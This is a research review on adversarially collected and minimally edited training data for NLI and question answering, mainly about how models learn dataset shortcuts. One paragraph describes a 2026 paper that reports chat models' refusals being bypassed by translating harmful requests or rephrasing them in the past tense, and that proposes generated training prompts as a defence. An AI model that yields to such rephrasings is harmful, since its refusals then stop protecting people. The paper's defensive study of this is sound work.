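Writers can also introduce new shortcuts. A RoBERTa model trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI did no better than chance on the ANLI tests, so the cues it had learned did not work there. When ANLI hypotheses were added to the training data, the model scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds, still without the passages. A RoBERTa model that was given the passages scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the later tests are very hard. Cues in the hypothesis could also account for nearly all of RoBERTa's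 advantage over guessing on rounds 2 and 3.

### Weaker and stronger models in the loop

The model that writers try to fool affects the examples they produce. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected three reading comprehension datasets, one each against BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, all trained on SQuAD. Writers asked a question about a passage and highlighted the answer, and the researchers kept only questions that the model got wrong. Writers fooled BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%.

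Bartolo and colleagues scored answers by word-overlap F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. An answer that scored 40% or less counted as wrong, so "New York City" could still count as correct when the expected answer was "New York".

They then trained fresh RoBERTa models on 10,000 questions from each dataset, and on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. Two of the tests, DROP and Natural Questions, came from other projects. DROP contains questions that often require counting or arithmetic, and its creators had also used BiDAF as an adversary. These are the F1 scores:

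| Training questions | SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Questions that fooled the weakest model were the best training data on most of these tests. They were almost as useful as RoBERTa's own failures for training a model to answer questions that had fooled RoBERTa, and they reduced accuracy on SQuAD much less. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a stronger adversary pushes writers further from the questions people normally ask. Adding all of SQuAD to the adversarial training questions eliminated the drop in SQuAD accuracy and narrowed the differences in results between the three datasets.

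BiDAF, which had no language-model pre-training, could not learn from the questions that fooled it. After training on them, it scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on SQuAD.

Some of the questions fooled the model by chance rather than through a shortcut. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data with a different random seed, the new model gave exactly the right answer to 16.1% of the test questions on which the original had scored zero. Retraining without new data therefore accounts for part of any improvement from zero on an adversarial test.

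The adversarial questions weakened some known shortcuts. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions that fooled RoBERTa, so matching words is less useful there for finding the answer. Fewer of the adversarial answers are dates, names or numbers, which makes it harder to guess an answer from the type the question asks for.

However, these questions also differed from SQuAD in who wrote them, what the writers were paid, and the instructions, which now told writers to ask hard questions. To isolate the effect of the adversarial model, researchers needed similar people to write questions about the same passages with and without it.

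### A randomised comparison

Kaushik and colleagues ran this experiment with 741 question writers. They randomly assigned each writer to try to fool BERT-large, to try to fool ELECTRA-large, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups received passages from the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia openings and wrote five questions about each passage. Every writer earned $0.75 for five questions, and those in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model.

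They also gave each dataset the same number of questions about each passage. For example, if three of the five adversarial questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into one dataset. Three of the five chosen at random went into a second, and three random questions from writers who had no model went into a third. This produced three training sets of about 11,300 questions each for BERT, and the same procedure produced three of about 14,600 each for ELECTRA. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set ten times, both alone and together with the 23,100 original questions.

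They tested the resulting models on the three adversarial datasets from Bartolo and colleagues and on twelve existing question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, TriviaQA and datasets of news and biomedical questions. The table gives RoBERTa's exact match scores for the questions collected with BERT in the loop. The last column is a simple average of the twelve scores.

| RoBERTa's fine-tuning data | Fooled RoBERTa | Fooled BERT | Fooled BiDAF | Twelve other datasets |
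|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 15.7 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| New, no model present | 12.8 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| New, random adversarial | 21.3 | 31.3 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| New, fooled BERT | 21.9 | 30.2 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| Original plus no model present | 16.1 | 26.6 | 43.4 | 47.7 |
| Original plus random adversarial | 24.6 | 35.7 | 50.6 | 47.0 |
| Original plus fooled BERT | 25.2 | 35.9 | 49.6 | 42.2 |

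Training on the questions that fooled BERT, instead of those written without a model, raised RoBERTa's scores on the adversarial tests by 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives the last two as 9.3 and 6.2.) But RoBERTa did worse on eleven of the twelve other datasets. The exception was DROP, which is also adversarial, where it scored 34.1 instead of 24.4.

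The other models benefited less. Training BERT on questions that had fooled it raised two of its scores on the adversarial tests by only 1.9 and 0.6 points and lowered another by 5.0. On all twelve other datasets, BERT did better when trained on questions written without a model, by more than ten points on seven of them. Training ELECTRA on questions written to fool it produced no clear gain on the adversarial tests.

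A simple explanation for most of these results is that models do best on questions like those they were trained on. If adversarial data had made RoBERTa rely less on shortcuts in general, its scores should also have risen on at least some of the ordinary datasets. The results do not rule out a smaller reduction in shortcut use, since a change in the mix of questions could have hidden it.

### Questions that fooled the model

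Comparing the two adversarial sets, which came from the same writers and passages, separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. On the twelve other datasets, RoBERTa averaged 43.9 after training on questions written without a model, 42.6 with a random sample of adversarial questions, and 38.0 with only the successful ones. As on the original development set, most of the loss came from excluding the questions that failed to fool the model.

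Keeping only the questions that fooled the model had little benefit. Across the three models, the random sample usually did as well as the successful questions on the adversarial tests, or better. When mixed with the original data, the random sample gave RoBERTa scores seven to nine points higher on those tests than questions written without a model did, and an average only 0.7 points lower on the other datasets. Mixing in only successful questions gave an average of 42.2 on the twelve datasets, compared with 46.6 for the original questions alone.

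One reason is that the selection changes what the questions are about. Kaushik and colleagues counted the opening words in the development sets, each of which has 1,130 questions:

| Question word | Fooled BERT | Random adversarial | No model present |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

BERT was probably good at finding people and dates, so writers who wanted the bonus learned to ask about other things, and the selection removed many of the remaining questions about people and dates. A model trained on the resulting set therefore gets few examples of the questions that are most common elsewhere. In samples of 100 questions, 11 of those that fooled BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 in the random adversarial set and 7 in the set written without a model. Despite explicit instructions not to, a few writers also asked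 about the text itself, such as what the largest number in the passage was.

Mislabelled and unclear questions are another likely reason. One question that fooled BERT was "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which has no single answer in the passage. Questions like this usually count as successes, so keeping only the successes concentrates flawed questions in the training data. Kaushik and colleagues discarded all the work of unreliable writers, but had other workers check only about 20% of the questions. In the NLI project, checkers reviewed every apparent model error and, in the later rounds, failed to confirm about half of them.

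Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers edit existing questions instead of inventing new ones, which would limit how much the mix of topics can change.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

All of this data came from a single round, so writers never faced a model trained on their earlier examples. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, argue that the benefit appears only after many rounds. Each time the model improves, writers have to look for a new weakness, so the examples from all the rounds together might cover most of what the task requires.

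Many rounds on a large collection of texts would have cost too much, so they reduced NLI to ten premises. Each was a paragraph from an old book, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. The model only had to decide whether a hypothesis followed from the paragraph. Separate groups of about 100 to 120 writers worked under three conditions:

- No model: writers saw no predictions.
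- Static model: writers tried to fool a RoBERTa-large model that stayed the same throughout.
- Dynamic model: writers began with the same RoBERTa model, but the researchers retrained it after every round.

Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round for twenty rounds. At least three other workers then labelled each hypothesis, and the researchers kept it if all three agreed, or if four out of five did after an initial disagreement. This left 7,684 hypotheses from the group without a model, 7,102 from the static condition and 6,911 from the dynamic one. The adversarial sets included hypotheses that had not fooled the model, so they resemble the random samples of Kaushik and colleagues more than the sets of successful questions.

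The main test consisted of about 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. Three of the study's authors and five other researchers wrote the hypotheses without a model in the loop, aiming to make them challenging and to cover many kinds of inference.

For the first four rounds, the data written without a model gave the highest accuracy, which agrees with the randomised study. This advantage disappeared as accuracy levelled off. After twenty rounds, the model trained on the dynamic data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on data written without a model. The model trained on the static data fell between them, and all three differences were statistically significant. The best dynamic model reached 84.4%, below the human average of 93.2%.

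Part of the advantage may be specific to the model the writers tried to fool. Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a later model which none of the writers had worked against. It scored 83.1% with the data written without a model, 84.6% with the static data and 85.8% with the dynamic data. The ranking was the same, but the dynamic data produced only 16% fewer errors than the data written without a model.

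Each dynamic example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because writers and checkers needed more time. Wallace and colleagues still consider dynamic examples better value in the long run, since adding ordinary ones helped little once accuracy had levelled off.

### More varied data

To find out why the later rounds helped, Wallace and colleagues compared equally large samples of 6,911 hypotheses from each condition:

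| Measure | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
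| Share of high-overlap hypotheses that are entailed | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The similarity score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences two sentences share. The dynamic hypotheses were the least alike, though the differences in vocabulary were small. Their grammar also became more complex from round to round, while grammar in the other two conditions stayed about the same.

The last row concerns the overlap rule and is easier to interpret alongside the overall rate of entailment. When writers worked without a model, 41.5% of all their hypotheses were entailed, compared with 54.2% of those that took over 90% of their words from the premise. In the dynamic data, the figures were 45.4% and 47.3%, so high overlap barely helped predict the label, even though nobody had told the writers about this shortcut.

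The drop in hypothesis-only accuracy partly reflects the more evenly balanced labels in the dynamic data. Always giving the more common answer would score about 58.5% on the data written without a model and 54.6% on the dynamic data. The hypothesis-only model beat this baseline by about 17 points on the former and 15 on the latter.

### The ten shared premises

Wallace and colleagues tested the final models from all three conditions on HANS and on the mismatched half of MNLI, and they scored about the same as the starting model. If balanced overlap had taught the model to stop using the overlap rule, its accuracy on HANS should have risen. Twenty rounds made the model better at judging new hypotheses about ten paragraphs it had already seen, but not measurably better on other texts.

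This limits how far the twenty-round study answers Kaushik and colleagues. Their randomised study tested models on twelve existing datasets, and only one of these, Natural Questions, was also the source of its training passages. The twenty-round study had nearly 700 verified hypotheses per paragraph, so a model can learn a lot about Faraday's family or the yellow fever experiments that is useless elsewhere. The new training sets in the randomised study had only three or four questions per passage. Matching the twenty-round study's density across all 10,000 of the randomised study's passages would take about seven million verified examples.

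Wallace and colleagues intended the ten paragraphs as a small-scale model of a much larger project that would run the loop across many texts. On that reading, the result on HANS is unsurprising, because nobody has yet covered enough texts. But the advantage might depend on returning to the same paragraph repeatedly, in which case it would vanish if each text received only a few examples. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

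The two studies are compatible, since both found that a small amount of adversarial data was worse than ordinary data on tests not written to fool a model. The later reversal shows that this can change as the data grow, at least when training and test examples concern the same texts. The studies also differ in task, how thoroughly they checked labels and whether the training set kept examples that failed to fool the model, so the number of rounds may not explain the whole difference.

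### Language models as writers

Since people are the main expense, recent work tries to automate what they do. *VAULT* (2025) describes a loop for NLI without human writers or checkers. It retrieves examples from SNLI to guide a language model in writing new ones. The target model then labels the new examples, and the system keeps only those the target model gets wrong. Several other language models judge the labels, and the examples they all agree on go into the training data. The paper claims that this can match or surpass human-curated data with a fraction of the examples, and reports gains at least two points larger than those of earlier automated methods.

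Ordinary machine-generated data can reproduce the shortcuts in existing datasets. When Zhang and Pavlick had Llama-2-7B write NLI pairs, the pairs had the same imbalance between overlap and entailment as MNLI. Keeping only the examples that the target model gets wrong should remove many of the pairs on which the shortcut works, but this kind of selection also did the most damage in the randomised study. Requiring the judges to be unanimous should remove some mislabelled examples, though it may also reject correctly labelled ones that are hard for language models in general, including counterexamples to shortcuts that the judges share.

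*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) tries to control the side effects of selection. Its system chooses which of the target model's failures to train on with a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and increasingly favours those that have earned the highest rewards. The system retrains the model on a mixture of original and selected examples, then calculates a reward that rises with robustness and falls with forgetting of the original data and with the number of examples used. RoBERTa-base improved from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI.

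These gains are hard to compare with gains from examples written by people. The starting score on ANLI is far above the 53.7% that RoBERTa reached in the original study after training on all three rounds, so the two evaluations probably differ in some important way. On MNLI, even the improved score is well below the 91% of a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI. The result suggests that selected synthetic examples can make up for part of the missing data, but it doesn't show that they remove a shortcut.

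Machine-generated examples can also produce the narrow improvement seen with human-written ones. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) reports error rates on NLI examples that a language model altered to change their labels. Averaged over the six possible label changes, training reduced the error rate from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original set of altered examples. On a new set testing the same kinds of change, the error rate fell from 15.0% to 12.1%, less than half the improvement on the original set.

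*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar failure in chat models to small, fixed training sets. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, but attackers can still get around the refusal by translating a request or putting it in the past tense. The paper proposes replacing the fixed set with a generative model that keeps producing new prompts. This model starts from a harmful answer and samples requests that could have led to it, which should cover more phrasings than any fixed set.

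## Training on minimally edited pairs

People who write new examples to fool a model often also change the topic and style of the data. Editing existing examples limits those changes. Counterfactually augmented data pairs existing examples with minimally edited copies that have a different correct label. Editors do not need to know which shortcuts the original data contains, but the method works only if their edits preserve the shortcut features and change enough of the features the model should use.

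### A film review and its edited copy

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked online workers to reverse the opinion in film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One negative review included the phrases "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and "3 stars out of 10". A worker made it positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and "3" to "8".

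The word "sports" now appears in one negative and one positive review, so within this pair it does not help predict the label. The same is true of every other feature the editor left unchanged. Suppose 80 of the 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative. If editors reverse all 100 opinions but keep that word, 80 of the copies are positive. Across all 200 reviews, "horror" appears equally often with each label.

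Edited pairs also provide both kinds of counterexample that Jha and colleagues used in their number task. Removing the intended feature from an example that has both features produces a shortcut-only example. Adding the intended feature to an example that has neither produces an intended-only example, which is hard to generate from templates.

### The original experiments

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton obtained 2,440 pairs of reviews, including 1,707 for training. Two workers edited each review, and the researchers kept one of the two versions at random. The workers often changed different words. On average, both workers changed only about a quarter of the positions that either one changed.

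They also extended part of SNLI. Workers wrote four edited versions of each sentence pair, two with a revised hypothesis and two with a revised premise, so that each type of edit covered both of the other labels. The training set has 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to edit a review and four to edit an NLI sentence.

The table gives accuracy on film reviews for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that uses word frequencies and ignores word order:

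| Training reviews | SVM: original tests | SVM: edited tests | BERT: original tests | BERT: edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| About 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| About 19,000 original plus 1,707 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

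The SVM did little better than guessing when trained on original reviews and tested on edited ones. Its most heavily weighted words included "horror" as a negative sign and "romantic" as a positive one. Training on edited reviews alone did not solve the problem, because the associations are reversed in those reviews. Training on both sets removed "horror" and "romantic" from the list of strong predictors.

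BERT relied less on such words to begin with. When trained on the combined set, it scored 1.7 points lower on in-distribution accuracy than when trained on the same number of original reviews. Adding the edits to 19,000 original reviews did not reduce in-distribution accuracy.

High accuracy on edited test reviews is limited evidence of robustness, because the same procedure produced the edited training reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton therefore also tested their models on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Training BERT on the combined set instead of the same number of original reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and these three sources, the combined set gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

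For NLI, the researchers tested BERT only on SNLI and its edited copies:

| Training pairs | Original tests | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,666 original plus 6,664 edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| About 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The edits clearly weakened one shortcut, using cues in the hypothesis alone. A small network that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on the original tests after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on the mixture. Editing the premise gives the same hypothesis different labels, so the network cannot fit those examples without the premise. These tests did not show whether BERT would do better on sentence pairs from another source.

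### Noise in edited and unedited words

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried to explain the gains on reviews. They began with a regression in which one feature causes the label and another merely correlates with that cause. The model gives the correlated feature no weight if the cause is measured exactly, but some weight if the measurement is noisy, because the feature then provides extra information about the cause. They argued that a neural network's imperfect representation of a text has a similar effect to this noise.

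If the edited words correspond to the cause, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a model rely more on shortcuts. Replacing the unedited words should do the opposite. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tested this on the 1,707 original training reviews. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had replaced all the words of one kind:

| Model and words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
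|---|---|---|
| SVM, edited words | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM, unedited words | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT, unedited words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The large losses on Yelp only weakly support the theory, because edited words such as "worst" express the opinion, and almost any explanation would predict that removing them reduces accuracy. The SVM's small gain is more informative, since it suggests that some of the unedited words had been misleading. BERT's accuracy on Yelp, by contrast, fell by 13.6 points, so the unedited words probably helped BERT more than they hurt it.

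The researchers ran a similar test on NLI, using words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. Replacing all of these words lowered BERT's accuracy on the matched half of MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, while replacing the other words lowered it only to 70.8%. However, the sample included only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and many of these had more highlighted words than other words, so part of the difference may reflect how many words the researchers replaced.

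### No advantage over ordinary SNLI data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the missing test of generalization in NLI in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa-base on the full set of about 8,300 original and edited pairs, on its 1,700 original pairs alone, and on each of five samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They did 20 training runs for each training set and tested the models on MNLI's validation pairs.

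The edited data gave better results than the 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. In a similar comparison in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021), RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on edited data and 73.8% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs. BERT scored 60.2% and 59.7% respectively, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Joshi and He suggest that a model with stronger pre-training can already learn from ordinary examples much of what it would learn from edited ones.

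Adding edits to a fixed set of originals helps, but the choice of baseline matters because the same effort could produce new examples instead. Huang and colleagues argue that if an edit takes as long to write as a new example, crowdsourced edits have no obvious value as training data.

They also counted the distinct word sequences in each training set:

| Training set | Different words | Different four-word sequences |
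|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs | 6,200 | 60,200 |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 4,800 | 42,500 |
| 1,700 original pairs | 3,500 | 21,500 |

A minimal edit repeats most of its source, so each edited example adds less new text than an ordinary one. This repetition also cancels the shortcuts. The counts are consistent with the edited set ranking above the 1,700 originals, but Huang and colleagues did not show that variety of wording caused the improvement.

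### Why partial edits can fail

Joshi and He offer a different explanation, based on the variety of the edits. Suppose a premise describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza. An editor can turn the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". But if every editor changes only the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, so it doesn't help a model predict the label.

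They made this argument precise with a linear model. The version below follows theirs but sets the noise variance to 1 throughout. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature has the value

*xᵢ* = *μᵢy* + noise

where the noise is independent for each feature. The number *μᵢ* is the feature's strength, or how closely it follows the label. An intended feature has the same strength in training and testing, while a shortcut's strength may change.

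A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight *wᵢ*, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. Least-squares training chooses the weights that minimise the average of (*y* − Σ*wᵢxᵢ*)². At the minimum, every feature *i* satisfies

average of *xᵢy* = Σⱼ *wⱼ* × (average of *xᵢxⱼ*)

In the original data, the average of *xᵢy* is *μᵢ*. The average of *xᵢxⱼ* is *μᵢμⱼ* for two different features, and 1 + *μᵢ*² for a feature multiplied by itself. Solving the equations gives

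*wᵢ* = *μᵢ* / (1 + *M*)

where *M* is the sum of the squared strengths of all the features. A shortcut receives weight by the same formula as an intended feature. The best shortcut-free classifier gives shortcuts no weight and applies the formula to the intended features alone, with *M* summed over only those features.

Now suppose editors change every intended feature and nothing else. Each edit reverses the label and shifts each intended feature by −2*μᵢy*, from its typical value for one label to its typical value for the other. A shortcut keeps its value *v*, so its products with the two labels are *v* and −*v*, which cancel, and the average of *xᵢy* for the shortcut is zero. Its average product with each intended feature is also zero, because the intended features reverse between original and copy while the shortcut does not. The solution therefore gives the shortcut a weight of zero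 and is exactly the shortcut-free classifier.

An intended feature that editors leave unchanged cancels out in the same way. Its value also appears once with each label, so it gets a weight of zero, however informative it was in the original data, and only the edited features keep any weight.

Whether partial edits are still worthwhile depends on how much of the intended signal they cover. As in Joshi and He's main comparison, let the squared strengths of the intended features add up to 1, and those of the shortcuts too. The classifiers then have these accuracies:

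| Training data | Shortcut works as in training | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits cover all of the intended signal | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Edits cover 80% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Edits cover 50% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Edits cover 20% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

When the shortcut is uninformative, partial edits help only if they cover more than half of the intended signal. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 77%, measuring error as the squared difference from the shortcut-free classifier's output. Their proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited intended features, and including it lowers the threshold to 50% on their measure too. When the shortcut is reversed, training on edits that cover only 20% of the signal works better than training on the original data.

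### Experiments with different types of edit

Joshi and He tested whether real models ignore the features that editors leave unchanged. They sorted the SNLI edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 original pairs and their 700 edited copies. The baseline was RoBERTa fine-tuned on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Word replacement might turn "swimming" into "running", and word insertion might turn "the man" into "the tall man". Phrase replacement is a broader type that can include single words.

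| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

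Each column is a test set made from one type of edit. Training on replaced or inserted words gave the best results on the same type of edit, but usually did worse than training on ordinary data on the other types. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because that category overlaps with several others.

The evidence that narrow edits do harm is weaker than this table suggests. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different samples of the data, training on replaced words beat the average for ordinary SNLI data on all six tests, though training on inserted words still did worse on four. In another experiment, only 10% of the 7,000 training pairs were edited copies. Training on one type of edit then gave only a small advantage on that type, and it no longer consistently reduced accuracy on the others. The ordinary examples apparently kept the model using features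 that the edits didn't cover.

Training on one type of edit sometimes improves accuracy on other types. BoolQ is a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. Joshi and He replaced 683 of its 9,427 training examples with edited ones. Training on examples with replaced words raised RoBERTa's accuracy on all five types of edit tested, and accuracy on changed quantities rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9%, but lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases by two or three points.

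Joshi and He tested variety directly by increasing the number of edit types while keeping the training set at 1,400 SNLI examples. They began with inserted words and added one type at a time. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and it exceeded the baseline when all of them were included. Since inserted words had transferred poorly, some of this improvement may have come from replacing them with more useful edits.

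Collecting more edits did not have the same effect as varying them. Below about 2,000 examples, training on edited SNLI data gave better results on MNLI than training on the same amount of ordinary data, but with more examples, ordinary data gave better results. Joshi and He think that workers keep making the same kinds of change, while each new ordinary example can add other features the model is meant to learn. This would explain why small, varied sets helped while Huang and colleagues' larger set did not.

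It may also explain why edits worked better for film reviews. Opinion words carry much of a review's sentiment, and an editor must change many of them to reverse the sentiment. But a single change to an action, number or place can reverse an NLI label and leave the other intended features unchanged.

### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

Edited pairs don't cancel a shortcut when the edit changes the shortcut feature itself. In SNLI, hypotheses with negation words already tend to be labelled contradictions. An editor who needs a contradiction can insert "no", which was among the most common insertions when workers turned entailed hypotheses into contradictions. Each such edit gives the model another example in which negation predicts the label.

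Joshi and He found that hypotheses with negation words were more often labelled contradictions in the edited dataset than in the original pairs. They also tested RoBERTa on examples where predicting contradiction from a negation word fails. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, its accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. On the negation stress test, the figures were 57.5% and 49.6%. Huang and colleagues had already found that training on edited data gave worse results on this test than training on only the 1,700 original pairs.

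The edits strengthened the overlap shortcut too. Among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words came from the premise, entailment was more common in the edited dataset than in the original pairs. RoBERTa scored below 10% on non-entailed HANS pairs with either kind of training data, so the HANS results could not show whether the edits had made the model worse.

### Choosing which edits to make

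Editors who can choose freely tend to make the first change that comes to mind. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) analysed a related problem with edits that change the shortcut but keep the label. In their example, a model must judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer likes the product. Ninety percent of reviewers are straightforward. The rest are sarcastic, using a positive tone for products they dislike and a neutral tone for products they like.

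An editor must rewrite a helpful, positive review as if the reviewer held the opposite opinion. The editor assumes that the reviewer is sincere and likes the product, so the edited review has a negative tone. If the reviewer was being sarcastic, the edited review should have a neutral tone. When every editor makes the likelier guess, the model learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but its response to neutral tones remains unconstrained, however many edits of the same kind are added.

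Mouli and colleagues propose giving editors suggested interpretations, either sampled according to their probability or chosen to cover all the likely ones. With sampling, about one in ten positive reviews in the example would get a neutral copy. Their result is a mathematical proof, so it does not measure how often real editors make this mistake. The same idea could apply to edits that change the label. A developer could assign one editor to change the action, another the number and a third the place, then check that no inserted word always appears with the same label.

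Joshi and He suggest a more automated version, in which a language model fills in different blanked-out parts of a text and people label the results. Early automatic edits worked less well than human ones. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tested four systems that rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored at most 78.4% after training on original and machine-edited reviews, compared with 83.3% with human edits and 80.0% with original reviews alone.

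In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write looser edits of reviews, which resemble the originals but vary more in wording. In some settings, training on these gave better results than training on human edits, both in-distribution and on other sources. But a looser edit is also more likely to change a shortcut along with the sentiment, so it loses some of the control that makes a minimal pair useful.

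Newer language models make it easy to produce many edits, but those edits may still repeat a few kinds of change. The narrow gains in the 2025 study of machine-written contrast sets suggest that even when a developer specifies the kinds of edit, the examples within each kind also have to vary.

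## Harder and more balanced data for large language models

Most experiments with counterexamples used models with fewer than a billion parameters, which could not do tasks like NLI without fine-tuning. A large language model can often do these tasks from a prompt alone. Fine-tuning it on one dataset can therefore make it worse on other data.

### Losses after fine-tuning on SNLI

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) on 10,000 SNLI pairs. Both models are closed, so developers can fine-tune them only by sending examples to the provider, which lets them choose the data but not change the training method.

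The team tested both models on SNLI and on eleven NLI test sets from other sources. They called a set challenging if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. The six challenging sets are the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, a set modelled on difficult MNLI pairs, a set about likely causes and effects, and a set of implied conclusions. The five easier sets include both halves of MNLI.

| Model | SNLI | Challenging sets | Easier sets |
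|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, original | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. The original models saw three solved examples in the prompt and reasoned step by step before answering. The fine-tuned models seem to have given only a label, so they may have lost accuracy partly by skipping the reasoning.

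Labelling standards probably matter too. In one test pair, neighbours whisper about a woman who litters her own yard, and the correct label for "the neighbours dislike this" is entailment. A model trained on literal photo captions might reasonably answer "neutral". Gemini's accuracy on the test set containing such pairs fell from 85.1% to 58.8%, the largest drop for either model on any test. Stacey and colleagues did not use a challenge set such as HANS, so their results do not show which rules the models learned.

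More data of the same kind did not help. When the training data grew from 5,000 to 20,000 SNLI pairs, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy stayed at about 59.6% on the challenging sets and fell from 81.0% to 79.2% on the easier sets.

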